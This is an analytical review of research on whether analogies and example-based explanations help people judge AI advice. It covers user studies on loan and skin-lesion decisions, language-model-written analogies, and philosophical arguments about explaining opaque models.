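Some models estimate how similar two things are, for example to match a search query with a page or a patient with earlier patients. In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) explain such an estimate by showing other pairs that the model treats similarly.

The main test case was a model that returns a distance between two sentences, with lower numbers for more similar sentences. To explain the distance for one pair, a program searches a collection for a small set of other pairs that best satisfies three aims overall. The model should give each of these pairs about the same distance as the original pair. The two sentences in each pair should be related in the same way as the original two. The chosen pairs should also differ from one another, so that a feature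 they happen to share does not look like the reason for the distance.

The second aim makes the result an analogy. For each pair of sentences, the program represents each sentence as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. It then checks whether the results for the two pairs point in a similar direction. These lists need not come from the model being examined, so although the distances describe that model, the similarity of the relation may be measured with different software.

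In one example, two sentences described foreign companies logging and fishing without proper controls, but only one mentioned a dolphin scheme. The model calculated a distance of 0.19 between them. As an analogy, the program found two sentences about Singapore's rank among the trading partners of the United States, with a distance of 0.21. Only one of these added that Singapore is a small city-state. A reader can infer that a little extra context accounts for the distance, but the explanation doesn't include this or any other reason.

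Another example was less convincing. Two sentences, one about a man playing a harp and the other about a man playing a keyboard, had a distance of 0.38. The three analogous pairs had distances of 0.40, 0.19 and 0.59, and the pair at 0.59 was about the rules for choosing players in cricket. Ramamurthy and colleagues measure how well a set of analogies fits the model by averaging the distances of its pairs. The average here is 0.39, almost the same as the original pair's 0.38, although two of the three pairs are far from that value.

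In the user study, 41 people used explanations to predict whether the model had rated each of ten sentence pairs as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Most had backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics. Each participant saw three explanations for every pair, rotated among five kinds. Participants predicted significantly better with the analogies than with either similar individual examples or a simple list of influential words. A more elaborate explanation based on words and their interactions worked about as well as the analogies.

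The participants also saw the model's distance for each analogous pair, and the program had chosen those pairs because their distances were close to the answer. Someone who saw three distances around 0.2 could guess "similar" without reading any of the sentences. Ramamurthy and colleagues report additional evidence that participants used their own judgement, but the design makes it hard to tell how much the analogies contributed beyond the numbers. An overseer normally knows the model's output already and wants to know the reason for it. The study did not test whether analogies help with that, and few of its participants resembled a caseworker.

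### Similar past cases

The simplest comparison of this kind shows the user similar earlier cases and their labels. Hüllermeier notes that showing several of these cases can also indicate how certain a prediction is. For example, a user can easily accept a predicted grade of B for a journal when nine of the ten most similar journals have that grade, but has reason to doubt it when their grades are mixed.

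What an analogy shows depends on how the program measures similarity. Two applicants may look alike because they have the same income and job, while the model's output depends only on missed payments. A program that compares recorded features finds similarities between the cases themselves. To find similarities in how a neural network processes the cases, it has to compare what the network computes from them, such as their activations. It can then show which training examples the network represents most like the new case, but not that these examples caused the output, since training on all the examples together shaped the weights.

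In 2019 Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google tested such explanations on 1,150 users of Quick, Draw!, an online game in which a neural network tries to recognise what the player is drawing. When the network failed, some players saw typical training drawings of the object they had meant to draw. Others saw training drawings that resembled their own attempt but showed different objects. Players who saw the typical drawings felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. The drawings of similar-looking objects did not always improve players' opinion of the system, possibly because they exposed the network's limitations.

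The explanation that makes the network look less capable may be the more useful one for an overseer. Drawings of dogs that resemble a player's cat indicate which categories the network confuses, while a set of typical cats shows her what a cat should look like, and perhaps that her drawing was to blame. The study measured impressions, so it cannot establish whether either group became better at anticipating the network's next failure.

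Examples can also make an AI system's errors seem more correct. In 2020 Courtney Ford, Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane reported two experiments, with 349 participants in total, in which people judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits. Some participants also saw similar digits from the training data, which the researchers had selected using information extracted from the network. These participants judged the network's misreadings to be more correct than people without examples did. If a network reads a badly written 9 as a 4, seeing 4s that resemble that 9 makes the mistake seem understandable. The examples may accurately explain how the error arose, but they are dangerous if an overseer accepts the answer because the mistake is understandable.

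### Analogies written by language models

Crowd workers soon run out of ideas. In a pilot by He and colleagues, they slowed down and repeated themselves after a handful of analogies. Language models can write any number, and Barakat and Kochmar (2026), in *Teaching Through Analogies*, tested in May 2026 where in the process they go wrong. Their targets were mostly school and university subjects such as atoms and encryption, not the outputs of AI systems. They divided the work into stages:

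1. A model proposes a familiar source for the target, such as the solar system for the atom.
2. It names the matching parts, such as the sun for the nucleus and the planets for the electrons.
3. It writes the explanation.
4. Another model scores the result.

The study tested 12 models. Most were small or inexpensive and none was among the strongest available in 2026, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do. In the main collection of 400 analogies, people had already recorded which parts matched.

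When the models received both lists of parts in random order, the best model, Grok-4-Fast, paired every part correctly in 78% of analogies. Earlier research had reported 62% for GPT-4 and 86% for people. When the models had to think of the source's parts themselves, the best result was 47% of parts correct. The 47% may understate their ability, because a program counted a part as correct only if it was close enough in meaning to the recorded answer, and more than one answer can suit a good analogy.

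Barakat and Kochmar compared six settings for the written explanations. The models received only the names of the source and target, the names with unpaired lists of parts, or the names with the parts already paired. Barakat and Kochmar tested each of these inputs with and without background descriptions. A program then scored how close each explanation was in meaning to one that a person had written, with 1 as the highest score.

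| Information supplied | Average similarity to the human explanation |
|---|---|
| Names only | 0.724 |
| Names and unpaired parts | 0.854 |
| Names and paired parts | 0.830 |

Each figure averages the results with and without background descriptions, which made almost no difference. The paper is inconsistent about whether paired or unpaired parts worked best, but both were clearly better than names alone. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the human explanations go through the recorded parts one by one, so a model given those parts will mention the same things whether or not it explains them better.

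To catch faulty mappings, Barakat and Kochmar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each analogy from 1 to 3 on whether the pairing makes intuitive sense, whether the parts correspond, and whether it would help a learner. When the source was each generating model's first suggestion, the analogies averaged 2.46 for intuitive sense but only 1.84 for correspondence of parts. The models were better at producing analogies that seem intuitive than analogies whose parts correspond. Choosing the source closest in meaning to the target lowered the correspondence score to 1.55. One model proposed gasoline as a source for gas diffusion, although the two are similar mostly in name.

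The judge's instructions included sample scores. One sample, which explained a neural network as a human brain, received the lowest mark on all three scales, on the grounds that the two share the word "neurons" but not their main mechanisms.

Claude, the judge, was least reliable at rating the correspondence of parts, which matters most here. Seven graduate students rated 45 of the analogies on the same scales. Claude's scores had an average correlation with theirs of 0.34 for the correspondence of parts, compared with 0.51 for helpfulness to a learner. The students also agreed least with one another on the first of these scales. Claude was generally better at ranking the candidates for a target, and its ranking correlated significantly with those of six of the seven students. But a ranking that correctly picks the best of three analogies does not show whether all three contain the same error.

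Barakat and Kochmar also tested the stages separately and did not measure how errors accumulate. They expect a badly chosen source to make the later parts and explanation worse. Wrong pairs of parts are easy to detect in their collection because people had recorded the right ones. For an AI system's output, somebody would first have to establish what the parts are and how they are related. A language model given only the output and a request for an analogy will fill in those relations itself, so overseers can learn nothing about the system from its analogy.

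Limiting the language model to finding the familiar half of the comparison would be safer. He et al. suggest something similar for their crowd workers. Once the relation between a concept and a label is known, a database of everyday facts could supply pairs with the same relation. A person could then check the proposed pair against the measured contribution. They would have to check what the pair implies as well as whether it is true, since the comparison with a beak was factually correct but still suggested too much.

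## Do analogies help laypeople judge AI advice?

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether analogies help people decide when to overrule an AI system, first with loan applications and then with photographs of skin lesions. Analogies did not improve people's reliance on the AI in either task. In the skin-lesion task, people followed correct advice more often when a plain sentence stated how much each medical sign mattered, but not when an analogy followed that sentence.

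### Comparing an AI system to the weather forecast

People often follow an accurate system less than they should. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues in which participants agreed with a system in about 75% of decisions when they knew nothing about its accuracy, and in only 80% when they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate. He et al. wondered whether people don't understand such percentages, in which case a familiar comparison might help.

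The 281 participants each accepted or rejected ten loan applications, using twelve details such as income and credit history. They decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. A group of 87 saw only the recommendation, and another 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate. The remaining 102 read the same figure and one of three comparisons: the system was about as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, the five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

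Final decisions were right 54% of the time with the recommendation alone, 55% with the accuracy figure and 48% with the figure and an analogy. The analogy group's score was significantly lower, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the system, how often people who were wrong adopted correct advice (RAIR) or how often people who were right resisted wrong advice (RSR). It is therefore unclear how the analogies would have lowered accuracy. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the system was right, since it reports seven correct predictions out of ten but lists four wrong ones among the selected cases.

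Whichever count is correct, participants would have done better by following every recommendation, since their accuracy averaged only 52%. In a pilot without any AI, 20 people were right in 43% of cases.

Also, no explanation of the 75% could have helped people identify the wrong recommendations, because the figure applies equally to all ten applications. An explanation could only have helped them decide how much weight to give the advice in general. For people as inaccurate as these, the sensible response was to follow nearly all the recommendations, so an analogy that conveyed the figure perfectly might have raised RAIR.

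The comparisons did affect how people felt. Participants rated the usefulness of the weather comparison at 3.74 out of 5, the vaccine comparison at 3.34 and the train comparison at 2.42. Those who knew the source well also felt that they understood the system better, though nobody tested whether they did. Of the 102 written comments, 57 were negative about the analogies and 32 were positive. Fourteen participants said that the percentage was clear enough already, and another fourteen did not know the source. Eight distrusted the source, including one who thought that weather forecasts were wrong most of the time. To that participant, the comparison suggested an accuracy well below 75%, just as a mistaken idea of how reservoirs work led students to wrong answers about batteries.

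To check whether such attitudes had distorted the result, He and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 248 new participants each saw all three comparisons. Everyone judged twelve applications in three blocks of four, with a different comparison and one wrong recommendation in each block. Participants were far more familiar with weather forecasts (5.08 out of 6) than with French trains (1.70), but none of the reliance measures differed significantly between the comparisons. He and colleagues take this to confirm that analogies were not enough to produce appropriate reliance. However, nobody worked without an analogy, so the experiment shows only that the choice among these three made little difference.

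### A sentence with and without an analogy

The skin-lesion experiment tested analogies given alongside the reasons for a particular answer. He and colleagues showed 280 people 14 photographs and asked whether each lesion was malignant or benign. Again, participants decided once alone and once after seeing the AI's advice, which was right on ten photographs and wrong on four. Most participants were laypeople, and 166 reported no knowledge or experience of skin cancer.

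The researchers assigned participants to five groups. One saw only the advice. The "concepts" group also saw which medical signs had counted and how strongly, for instance that the absence of "streaks – type 1" was strong evidence. The "sentence" group instead read that such streaks are definitely a sign of malignancy, so their absence helps to predict "benign". A fourth group read the same sentences, each followed by an everyday comparison, such as a beak being a definite sign of a bird. The last group read the sentences and could click a button to see the comparison.

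The table shows the average for each group. Accuracy after disagreement is the share of correct final decisions among cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Group | Accuracy after disagreement | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Concepts | 49% | 49% | 48% |
| Sentence | 65% | 70% | 35% |
| Sentence and analogy | 51% | 54% | 39% |
| Sentence, analogy on request | 55% | 58% | 43% |

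The sentence group did significantly better than the first two groups and the analogy group on both accuracy after disagreement and RAIR. Adding the analogy cut RAIR from 70% to 54%, which was about the same as RAIR with no explanation.

The sentence made people more willing to accept correct advice, but there is no sign that it helped them catch errors. RSR did not differ significantly between groups, and the sentence group's was among the lowest. Because the AI was usually right, switching to its answer more often would by itself tend to raise accuracy after disagreement. Final accuracy over all 14 photographs was between 62% and 65% in every group, while the AI alone scored 71%.

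The results for individual photographs show that the participants were far from reliable overseers. Across all groups, correct advice raised average accuracy from 56% to 80% on ten photographs, and wrong advice lowered it from 40% to 22% on the other four.

Some of the sentence group's lead may also be due to chance. People in the on-request group read the same sentences unless they clicked the button, yet their RAIR was 58%. Either the comparisons did harm even when people had asked for them, or two groups that saw nearly the same explanations can differ by several points. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant, and the analysis does not separate people who clicked from those who did not.

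The analogies seemed helpful to 51.6% of people who could choose whether to see them, but to only 24.5% of those who always saw them. Having the choice probably let people skip analogies they did not need. One participant said that an analogy for something straightforward can seem condescending. But perceived helpfulness did not correlate significantly with any measure of reliance.

He and colleagues had also expected analogies to reduce mental effort, and expected analogies on request to save time. Neither happened:

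| Group | Mental demand (−7 to 7) | Time for all 14 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | −0.02 | 462 seconds |
| Concepts | 2.05 | 548 seconds |
| Sentence | 2.62 | 575 seconds |
| Sentence and analogy | 2.13 | 574 seconds |
| Sentence, analogy on request | 2.95 | 658 seconds |

All four kinds of explanation significantly increased mental demand and time compared with advice alone. Adding analogies to the sentences did not significantly change the effort of reading them. Analogies also did not help people learn. When participants picked out the signs of malignant and benign lesions after the task, the sentence group scored 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the analogy group scored 0.56.

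### Why did the analogies remove the gain?

The results suggest that the analogies that He and his co-authors tested do not help laypeople judge AI advice, but these were all of one kind. Each repeated the strength of a percentage or phrase, such as "definitely a sign", that the participant had just read. Neither experiment included an analogy that described a cause, such as cracks appearing in a wall because the ground has moved, so we don't know whether one would have done better.

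The randomly chosen skin-lesion comparisons added no information about the model to the sentences before them, so they were unlikely to improve decisions. But people who read a sentence and an analogy had a RAIR 16 points lower than people who read the sentence alone. Redundancy alone should have left the two groups equal, so something else must explain the difference.

He and colleagues think participants in the loan task overrated their own skill. Someone who believes she is right 80% of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time, however well she understands the figure. In a later dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, He (2025) concludes from a wider series of experiments that people who misjudge their own competence may rely on AI too little. The responses to one of the skin lesions fit this well. Only 4% of participants first classified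 it correctly as benign, but participants were more confident about it than about any other photograph. After the AI gave the correct answer, 63% were still wrong.

Overconfidence may therefore explain why people in all the groups ignored good advice, but not why people who were given analogies did worse. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so each group should have contained about as many overconfident people. To explain the difference, the analogies would have to make people more confident in themselves or more wary of the AI. He et al. suggest that comparisons with forecasts and vaccines reminded participants that the system could fail. That is possible, but the loan experiment did not measure how risky people thought the advice was or how well they thought they were doing.

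Another possibility is that implausible comparisons made participants trust the AI somewhat less. Participants in the skin-lesion study complained that they could not connect the comparisons with the medical signs or that the comparisons made no sense. One wrote that the analogies were "essentially saying water is wet". Participants who found the analogies more helpful also tended to trust the AI more, but the correlations were about 0.3 and do not show which came first.

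The direct evidence on trust is confusing. He et al. write that trust did not differ significantly between the five groups, yet their statistics show a significant difference in trust in the developers' intentions (*p* = 0.002). They do not report which group trusted the developers least. In the second loan experiment, people's trust in the vaccine, the forecast or the trains was almost unrelated to how they used the AI's advice. This counts against the idea that distrust of the thing an AI is compared to simply carries over to the AI, although someone can trust a vaccine and still find it a silly comparison for a loan program.

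The times in the skin-lesion study suggest a simpler explanation, that the analogies were clutter. Each photograph came with four to seven explanations, so people in the analogy group had at least 56 comparisons to read. At three seconds each, that would have taken almost three minutes, but on average the group finished one second sooner than the sentence group. Times varied a lot between people, though probably not enough to hide a difference of three minutes. Many participants must have skipped the comparisons or hurried through the sentences before them, and those who hurried would have missed the information that helped the sentence group.

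Redundancy therefore cannot fully explain the loss, and overconfidence cannot explain the difference between groups unless the analogies themselves increased it. The data cannot separate the effects of distrust and distraction. Doing so would require one group to read plausible analogies, another implausible ones of the same length, and a third irrelevant text. According to He's dissertation, analogies may also give people an illusion of understanding that leads them to rely on AI too much. The skin-lesion results do not show that pattern, since people given analogies accepted correct advice less often than the sentence group and resisted wrong advice about equally often.

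### Analogies for medical risks

Research on medical risks gives some reason to expect more from analogies. He and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero used familiar comparisons, such as likening the link between a medical measure and its purpose to the link between a car alarm and theft. The analogies helped people who were good with numbers on difficult medical problems, and people who were less good with numbers on easy ones. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero concluded that analogies help when a problem is neither too hard for the reader nor so easy that the reader would solve it without one. The most helpful analogies used a familiar source whose relation closely matched the one being explained.

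The loan comparisons may have failed this test on both counts. Many participants already understood 75%, so an analogy could improve little, and the loan decisions were difficult for other reasons. The experiment did not show that understanding the figure better fails to help, because nobody measured how well participants understood it. He and colleagues infer this from indirect evidence, such as finding no relation between participants' comfort with numbers and their reliance on the system.

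An analogy can also change how large a risk seems without making people better at telling risks apart. In *From chance to choice*, Barilli, Savadori and colleagues asked people to imagine drawing a winning ball from a jar. This made both a good outcome (winning a million euros) and a bad one (catching malaria on a trip to Africa) seem less likely. In a second experiment, about hepatitis A, only one of two versions of the analogy lowered the perceived risk.

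He and colleagues give figures for two of the risks. On a seven-point scale, the analogy lowered the rating of a 1 in 100 chance from 3.5 to 2.5 and that of a 1 in 900 chance from 3.1 to 2.1, so the gap between them stayed at 0.4 points. A patient would have worried less about both risks but been no better at choosing between them. An overseer has a similar problem if an analogy changes how much she trusts an AI system in general, because she needs to trust its right answers more than its wrong ones. The jar result also fits poorly with the suggestion that analogies made loan participants more aware of risk, since the jar analogy made the risk seem smaller.

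Results from other studies conflict on who benefits. In a 2013 experiment by Stefania Pighin and colleagues, comparisons helped people who were good with numbers to tell a risk of 1 in 5,390 from risks of 1 in 770 and 1 in 110, but did not help people who were less good with numbers. In a 2009 study by Carmen Keller and colleagues, people who were good with numbers could tell risks apart on a graphic called a risk ladder, but the others could do so only when the ladder also compared each risk to smoking a certain number of cigarettes a day. The cigarette comparison may have worked because it gave each level of risk its own value. The loan analogies, by contrast, compared every recommendation to the same forecast or vaccine.

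Readers may value an analogy even if it doesn't improve their decisions. *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding* reports two online studies in which US participants read about climate change. Those who read an analogy comparing climate change to a medical decision, preparing for a disaster or a courtroom trial rated the information as more helpful than those who read the same kind of information without an analogy.

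### Teaching beginners how a neural network works

Analogies might be more useful in an overseer's training, before the work begins. Cristescu (2025) tested this in a small study for a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Conceptual Bridges in Machine Learning*, using analogies that GPT-4o wrote to explain ten concepts from a basic kind of neural network. Fifteen people with at least a bachelor-level knowledge of machine learning, most of them students, rated the analogies. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, at 0.119 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

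Cristescu tested four of the analogies with 23 students who had never studied machine learning. One compared the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step of training, to a hiker's stride. Another compared overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones, to memorising the answers to a practice exam. Twelve students read only formal definitions, and the other eleven also read the analogies. Each student answered one multiple-choice question per concept before reading and another afterwards.

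| Concept | Average gain, definition only | Average gain, definition and analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.167 | 0.273 |
| Overfitting and when to stop training | 0.000 | 0.273 |
| Hidden layers | 0.333 | 0.364 |
| Bias (a constant added to a neuron's sum) | 0.667 | 0.273 |

None of the differences was significant. The average gain across the four concepts was 0.29 in one group and 0.30 in the other. The largest difference was for bias, which GPT-4o had compared to the baseline setting of a thermostat. Students who read only the definition of bias gained more than twice as much as those given the analogy. With so few students and one question per concept, the study could have missed a useful benefit or a real harm.

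Students who read the analogies also rated their confidence higher, at 3.61 out of 5 compared with 3.03. This difference could also easily be due to chance. If a larger study found the same increase in confidence but no gain in knowledge, that would be a reason not to use such analogies to train overseers, who need to know the limits of what they understand.

Cristescu tested whether students understood the concepts, not whether they could apply them to a system's outputs, so even a clear gain would not have settled whether analogies help people judge advice. Someone can learn what a hidden layer is and still not know whether a particular lesion is malignant. A lesson on overfitting is more promising, because it could teach an overseer to be careful with cases that look unlike the training data.

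### Analogies written by language models

Most of the analogies in the Delft decision experiments came from crowd workers or the researchers. Current language models might write more apt ones, but they also make mistakes that a layperson may not notice. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025), GPT-4o wrote three analogies for each of ten concepts from Chinese school textbooks on physics and biology, and only 16 of the 30 were correct. GPT-4o then chose the best analogy for each concept, and its choices still included an incorrect one. A newer model would probably make fewer errors. The study examined analogies for teaching science, and its participants did not oversee an AI system.

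Recent experiments that measure decisions, such as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, have tested explanations other than analogies. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions alone with predictions accompanied by explanations of varying persuasiveness, over about 6,400 decisions. People followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The explanations meant to be most persuasive did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

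No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people analogies written by a language model and measured whether they accepted correct advice and overruled wrong advice. The skin-lesion experiment remains the closest test, and it used brief comparisons from a fixed list. An analogy that a current model writes for a specific case could be more relevant than a comparison to a beak or a bird, but it could also be more persuasive when the advice is wrong.

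## What can an analogy convey when the system's internal relations are unknown?

The analogies in the Delft experiments did not have to describe how the AI worked, but overseers often want an explanation that does. A caseworker who hears that a summarising tool is like a new clerk may want to know why it leaves things out, and an answer would have to describe how the parts of the tool are related. When nobody knows this, the explainer faces the following argument:

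1. An analogy explains how a system works by pairing relations within the source with relations within the target.
2. An explainer has grounds for such a pairing only if she has evidence about the relations within the target.
3. For an opaque system, her evidence covers inputs and outputs but not the internal relations that connect them.
4. She can therefore match the system's behaviour, but anything she adds about its mechanism comes from the source alone.

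An analogy limited to behaviour can still be useful, because an overseer mostly has to judge behaviour. But an overseer who is told that a system is "like a new clerk" will think of a clerk's reasons as well as a clerk's habits, and nothing in the comparison shows that only the habits are supported.

The argument depends on what the explainer knows rather than what the listener knows. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow the philosopher Paul Humphreys in treating opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for someone's purposes. The same system can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another. A Home Office caseworker may not know the rule behind an IPIC recommendation, but a colleague who does could build a sound analogy on it. With a trained neural network, even the developers may know every weight without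 knowing what the weights do together. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity and traces each to just one of five common properties of such networks.

### Two models with the same record

Suppose a bank is choosing between two loan models. One approves anyone who earns at least €3,000 a month. The other ignores income and approves anyone whose postcode is on a list of prosperous districts. The bank runs both on 1,000 past applicants. Of these, 600 earned at least €3,000 and lived in a listed district, and the other 400 did neither, so the models agree on every applicant.

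A trainer who has seen only these results tells the staff that the bank's new model "decides like a cautious bank officer". She could equally have compared it to an insurer who sets premiums by neighbourhood.

| Applicant | Past cases | Income model | Postcode model | Cautious officer | Neighbourhood insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, prosperous district | 600 | Approves | Approves | Approves | Approves |
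| Low income, poor district | 400 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| High income, poor district | 0 | Approves | Refuses | Approves | Refuses |
| Low income, prosperous district | 0 | Refuses | Approves | Refuses | Approves |

Both comparisons fit both models on every past case. A woman who earns €5,000 a month then moves to a poor district and applies for a loan. Staff who think of a cautious officer will expect an approval, because her income has not changed. They will be right only if the bank bought the income model, because the postcode model would reject her. The past cases gave the trainer no reason to compare the model to an officer rather than an insurer, so the staff's prediction came from the trainer's choice of comparison.

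The staff can still draw some candidate inferences. They can expect the model to approve the next high earner from a prosperous district and to refuse the next low earner from a poor one. If future applicants resemble past ones, they can also estimate how often the comparison will mislead them. Let *p* be the share of applicants whose income and district point in opposite directions. The chance of seeing no such applicants in 1,000 cases is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. Such applicants are therefore probably rarer than three in a thousand. The estimate no longer holds if the population changes, for instance because a developer builds expensive flats in a poor district.

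The analogy does not support inferences about the model's reasons, even for the 1,000 applicants in the record. A cautious officer refuses a low earner because she might not manage the repayments. The postcode model refuses the same person because of her address, so a letter that cited her income would give a false reason for a correctly predicted decision. The analogy also suggests that the model would query an income that looked like a typing error, or take more care over a larger loan, as officers do, but nobody has observed it doing either.

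In this case the bank could tell the two models apart with a single run, using an invented applicant with a high income and a poor postcode. But somebody has to think of separating those two features. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and 1,000 records cover at most 0.1% of them. An interview transcript or a photograph doesn't come with a list of features. Kästner and Crook point out that there are often too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, and they conclude that testing alone cannot rule out unpredictable failures.

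### Is it enough to know what the system is for?

One reply to the argument is that overseers need to predict a system, not understand its parts. Psychologists distinguish a functional understanding, based on purposes, from a mechanistic one, based on parts and causes. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, repeats their example of an alarm clock, which beeps because a circuit has closed and also because its owner set it to wake her at a certain time. The owner can predict the beep without knowing about the circuit.

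Someone who knows what an alarm clock is for also has a standard for judging it, and knows that it has failed if it stays silent at the set time. An analogy can convey such a standard for an opaque system. A trainer might say that the summarising tool has the same job as a clerk who prepares a file for a judge, so a missing date counts as a fault even if the summary reads well. This comparison is safe because the office that uses the tool sets the standard, and the trainer can know it without knowing anything about the network.

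However, staff can't predict a model's decisions from a standard alone. Both loan models have the same function, to select people who will repay, yet they disagree about the woman who moved. Páez reports evidence that people generalise more readily from properties they understand in terms of function. He infers that a functional understanding makes it easier to conclude that similar inputs will produce similar decisions. Staff who reason this way will do well with ordinary applicants, but they will be misled when a new applicant resembles earlier ones except in the single feature the model uses.

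Páez rejects functional understanding as a sufficient goal. A model may have learned patterns that held in past data but will not hold in future data (dataset shift), so a good record cannot by itself justify trust. He adds that assigning responsibility for an unexpected and harmful decision requires knowing why the model made it, which a record of accuracy does not show.

### True enough for a purpose

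Páez offers a more ambitious defence of imperfect accounts. Philosophers of science have traditionally required an explanation to be true, and he thinks nobody can meet this condition for a black-box model's decisions. He therefore proposes that researchers aim for understanding, which people can gain from representations that are not literally true. Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals to explain natural selection, although the two processes differ in many ways. A subway map alters the distances between stations and the position of the tunnels, which helps passengers find their way. Páez follows the philosopher Catherine Elgin in calling such representations "true enough" for some purposes and not for others.

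*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts two theories of explanation. On a non-pragmatic theory, an explanation is the correct answer to a question, whether or not the audience can follow it. On a pragmatic theory, it is a good answer for a particular explainer to give a particular audience. The paper favours the pragmatic theory for AI because human users have to understand the answer, but it acknowledges that it is hard to keep "good" from becoming merely subjective.

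On this view, the officer analogy may be true enough for a branch employee who tells ordinary applicants what to expect. It is not true enough for an auditor who has to find out whether the bank disadvantages people from poor districts, since it could be wrong about that. The purpose determines which errors matter, and the analogy must avoid those errors. Páez similarly says that the subway map must still have the right lines, stations and intersections.

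The mapmaker knows where the tunnels run, so they can choose which facts to distort. A trainer who compares an opaque loan model to a bank officer can't make that choice, because she doesn't know how the model reaches its decisions. Her analogy may simplify a detail or replace the only feature the model uses, and she can't tell which.

Páez's preferred solution is a second, simpler model that approximates the opaque one, such as a short decision tree. He requires it to be as faithful as possible and its limits to be stated, so that users know where it fails. These are sensible demands, but a simple model fitted only to past outputs can match those outputs without capturing how the opaque model decides. The rule "approve if income is at least €3,000" reproduces all 1,000 decisions of the postcode model, so it would score perfectly for fidelity on those records. It would still be wrong about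 every applicant whose income and district would lead to different decisions.

### Treating the system as if it had goals

People predict one another's behaviour without knowing anything about neurons, by assuming that others have beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance, and it also works on some machines. Someone playing chess against a computer can expect it to take an undefended queen, because a player who wanted to win would do so.

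*Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues, 2022) combines this strategy with structure mapping in software that interprets unfamiliar behaviour using a library of earlier events with known reasons. In the paper's example, a customer is filling her car at a petrol station when a stranger approaches, and she runs away. The library contains one event in which a stranger approached a customer to ask for directions, and another in which a customer ran because her car had caught fire. Neither fully matches the new event, but by combining parts of both, an observer who has never heard of carjacking can infer that the customer ran because she felt threatened by the stranger.

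This analogy is about a target whose internal relations are unknown, since nobody can see the customer's thoughts. It is a reasonable guess, because people generally run from threats. But the customer might have run because the stranger told her that her child had wandered into the road. Stacy and colleagues call such inferences hypotheses, which may even contradict other facts about the target. In their view, the advantage of inferring a reason is that it yields predictions people can check.

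Stacy and colleagues also tested simulated agents that had learned by trial and error to earn rewards, and their results illustrate how little a record of behaviour may reveal. They measured the distance between typical sequences of events and new observations, with 0 meaning a perfect match. One behaviour was chopping down a tree, and another was looking for leisure or shelter depending on the weather. New observations of the weather behaviour had an average distance of 0 from the typical chopping sequence, the same as new observations of chopping. Stacy and colleagues treat this ambiguity as a reason to add an analogy with a known rationale. An analogy can propose a rationale, but if the recorded events fit two behaviours equally well, only further observation can show which rationale is right.

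The same thing happens with the loan models. An employee who adopts the intentional stance might suppose that the model wants to avoid bad debts. She might then suppose it believes that low earners often default, or equally that people from poor districts do. The goal is the same either way, and her uncertainty about the mechanism has become uncertainty about which belief to attribute to the model.

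Another drawback for oversight is that the stance predicts what a sensible agent would do, whereas an overseer most needs to anticipate when the system will do something else. A caseworker who assumes the summarising tool is trying to include every important fact has little reason to search the transcript for a missing date.

### Science and hidden targets

Scientists also reason by analogy about things they cannot inspect, and a dispute about black holes shows what such reasoning requires. In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should emit faint radiation. According to *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), the radiation from a black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature about a hundred million times lower than that of the microwave radiation that fills space. This makes a direct test effectively impossible.

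In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying a fluid instead. If water drains from a bath so fast that at some point it outruns sound, then no sound from beyond that point can travel back up. The point acts on sound as the edge of a black hole, its horizon, acts on light, and physicists call such a system a "dumb hole" because it is mute. The equations for sound in a suitable fluid have the same form as those that Hawking used for light. In suitable units, the predicted temperatures are

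black hole: *T* = *κ* / 2*π*

dumb hole: *T* = (d*v*/d*r*) / 2*π*

where *κ* is the black hole's surface gravity and d*v*/d*r* is how quickly the fluid's speed changes with distance at the horizon. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting the fluid version of the radiation in an extremely cold gas.

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that results of this kind could confirm that real black holes radiate. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

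1. A model describes the fluid adequately under the conditions of the experiment.
2. Another model describes black holes adequately under the corresponding conditions.
3. The two models have the same mathematical form.
4. Nobody can observe the radiation of a black hole directly.
5. Experimenters observe the corresponding radiation in the fluid, so black holes radiate too.

Dardashti and colleagues require more than shared equations. They also require independent arguments that the effect does not depend on what the system is made of, and they want experimenters to find it in several different kinds of system. In their view, physicists had not yet met these conditions at the time of writing.

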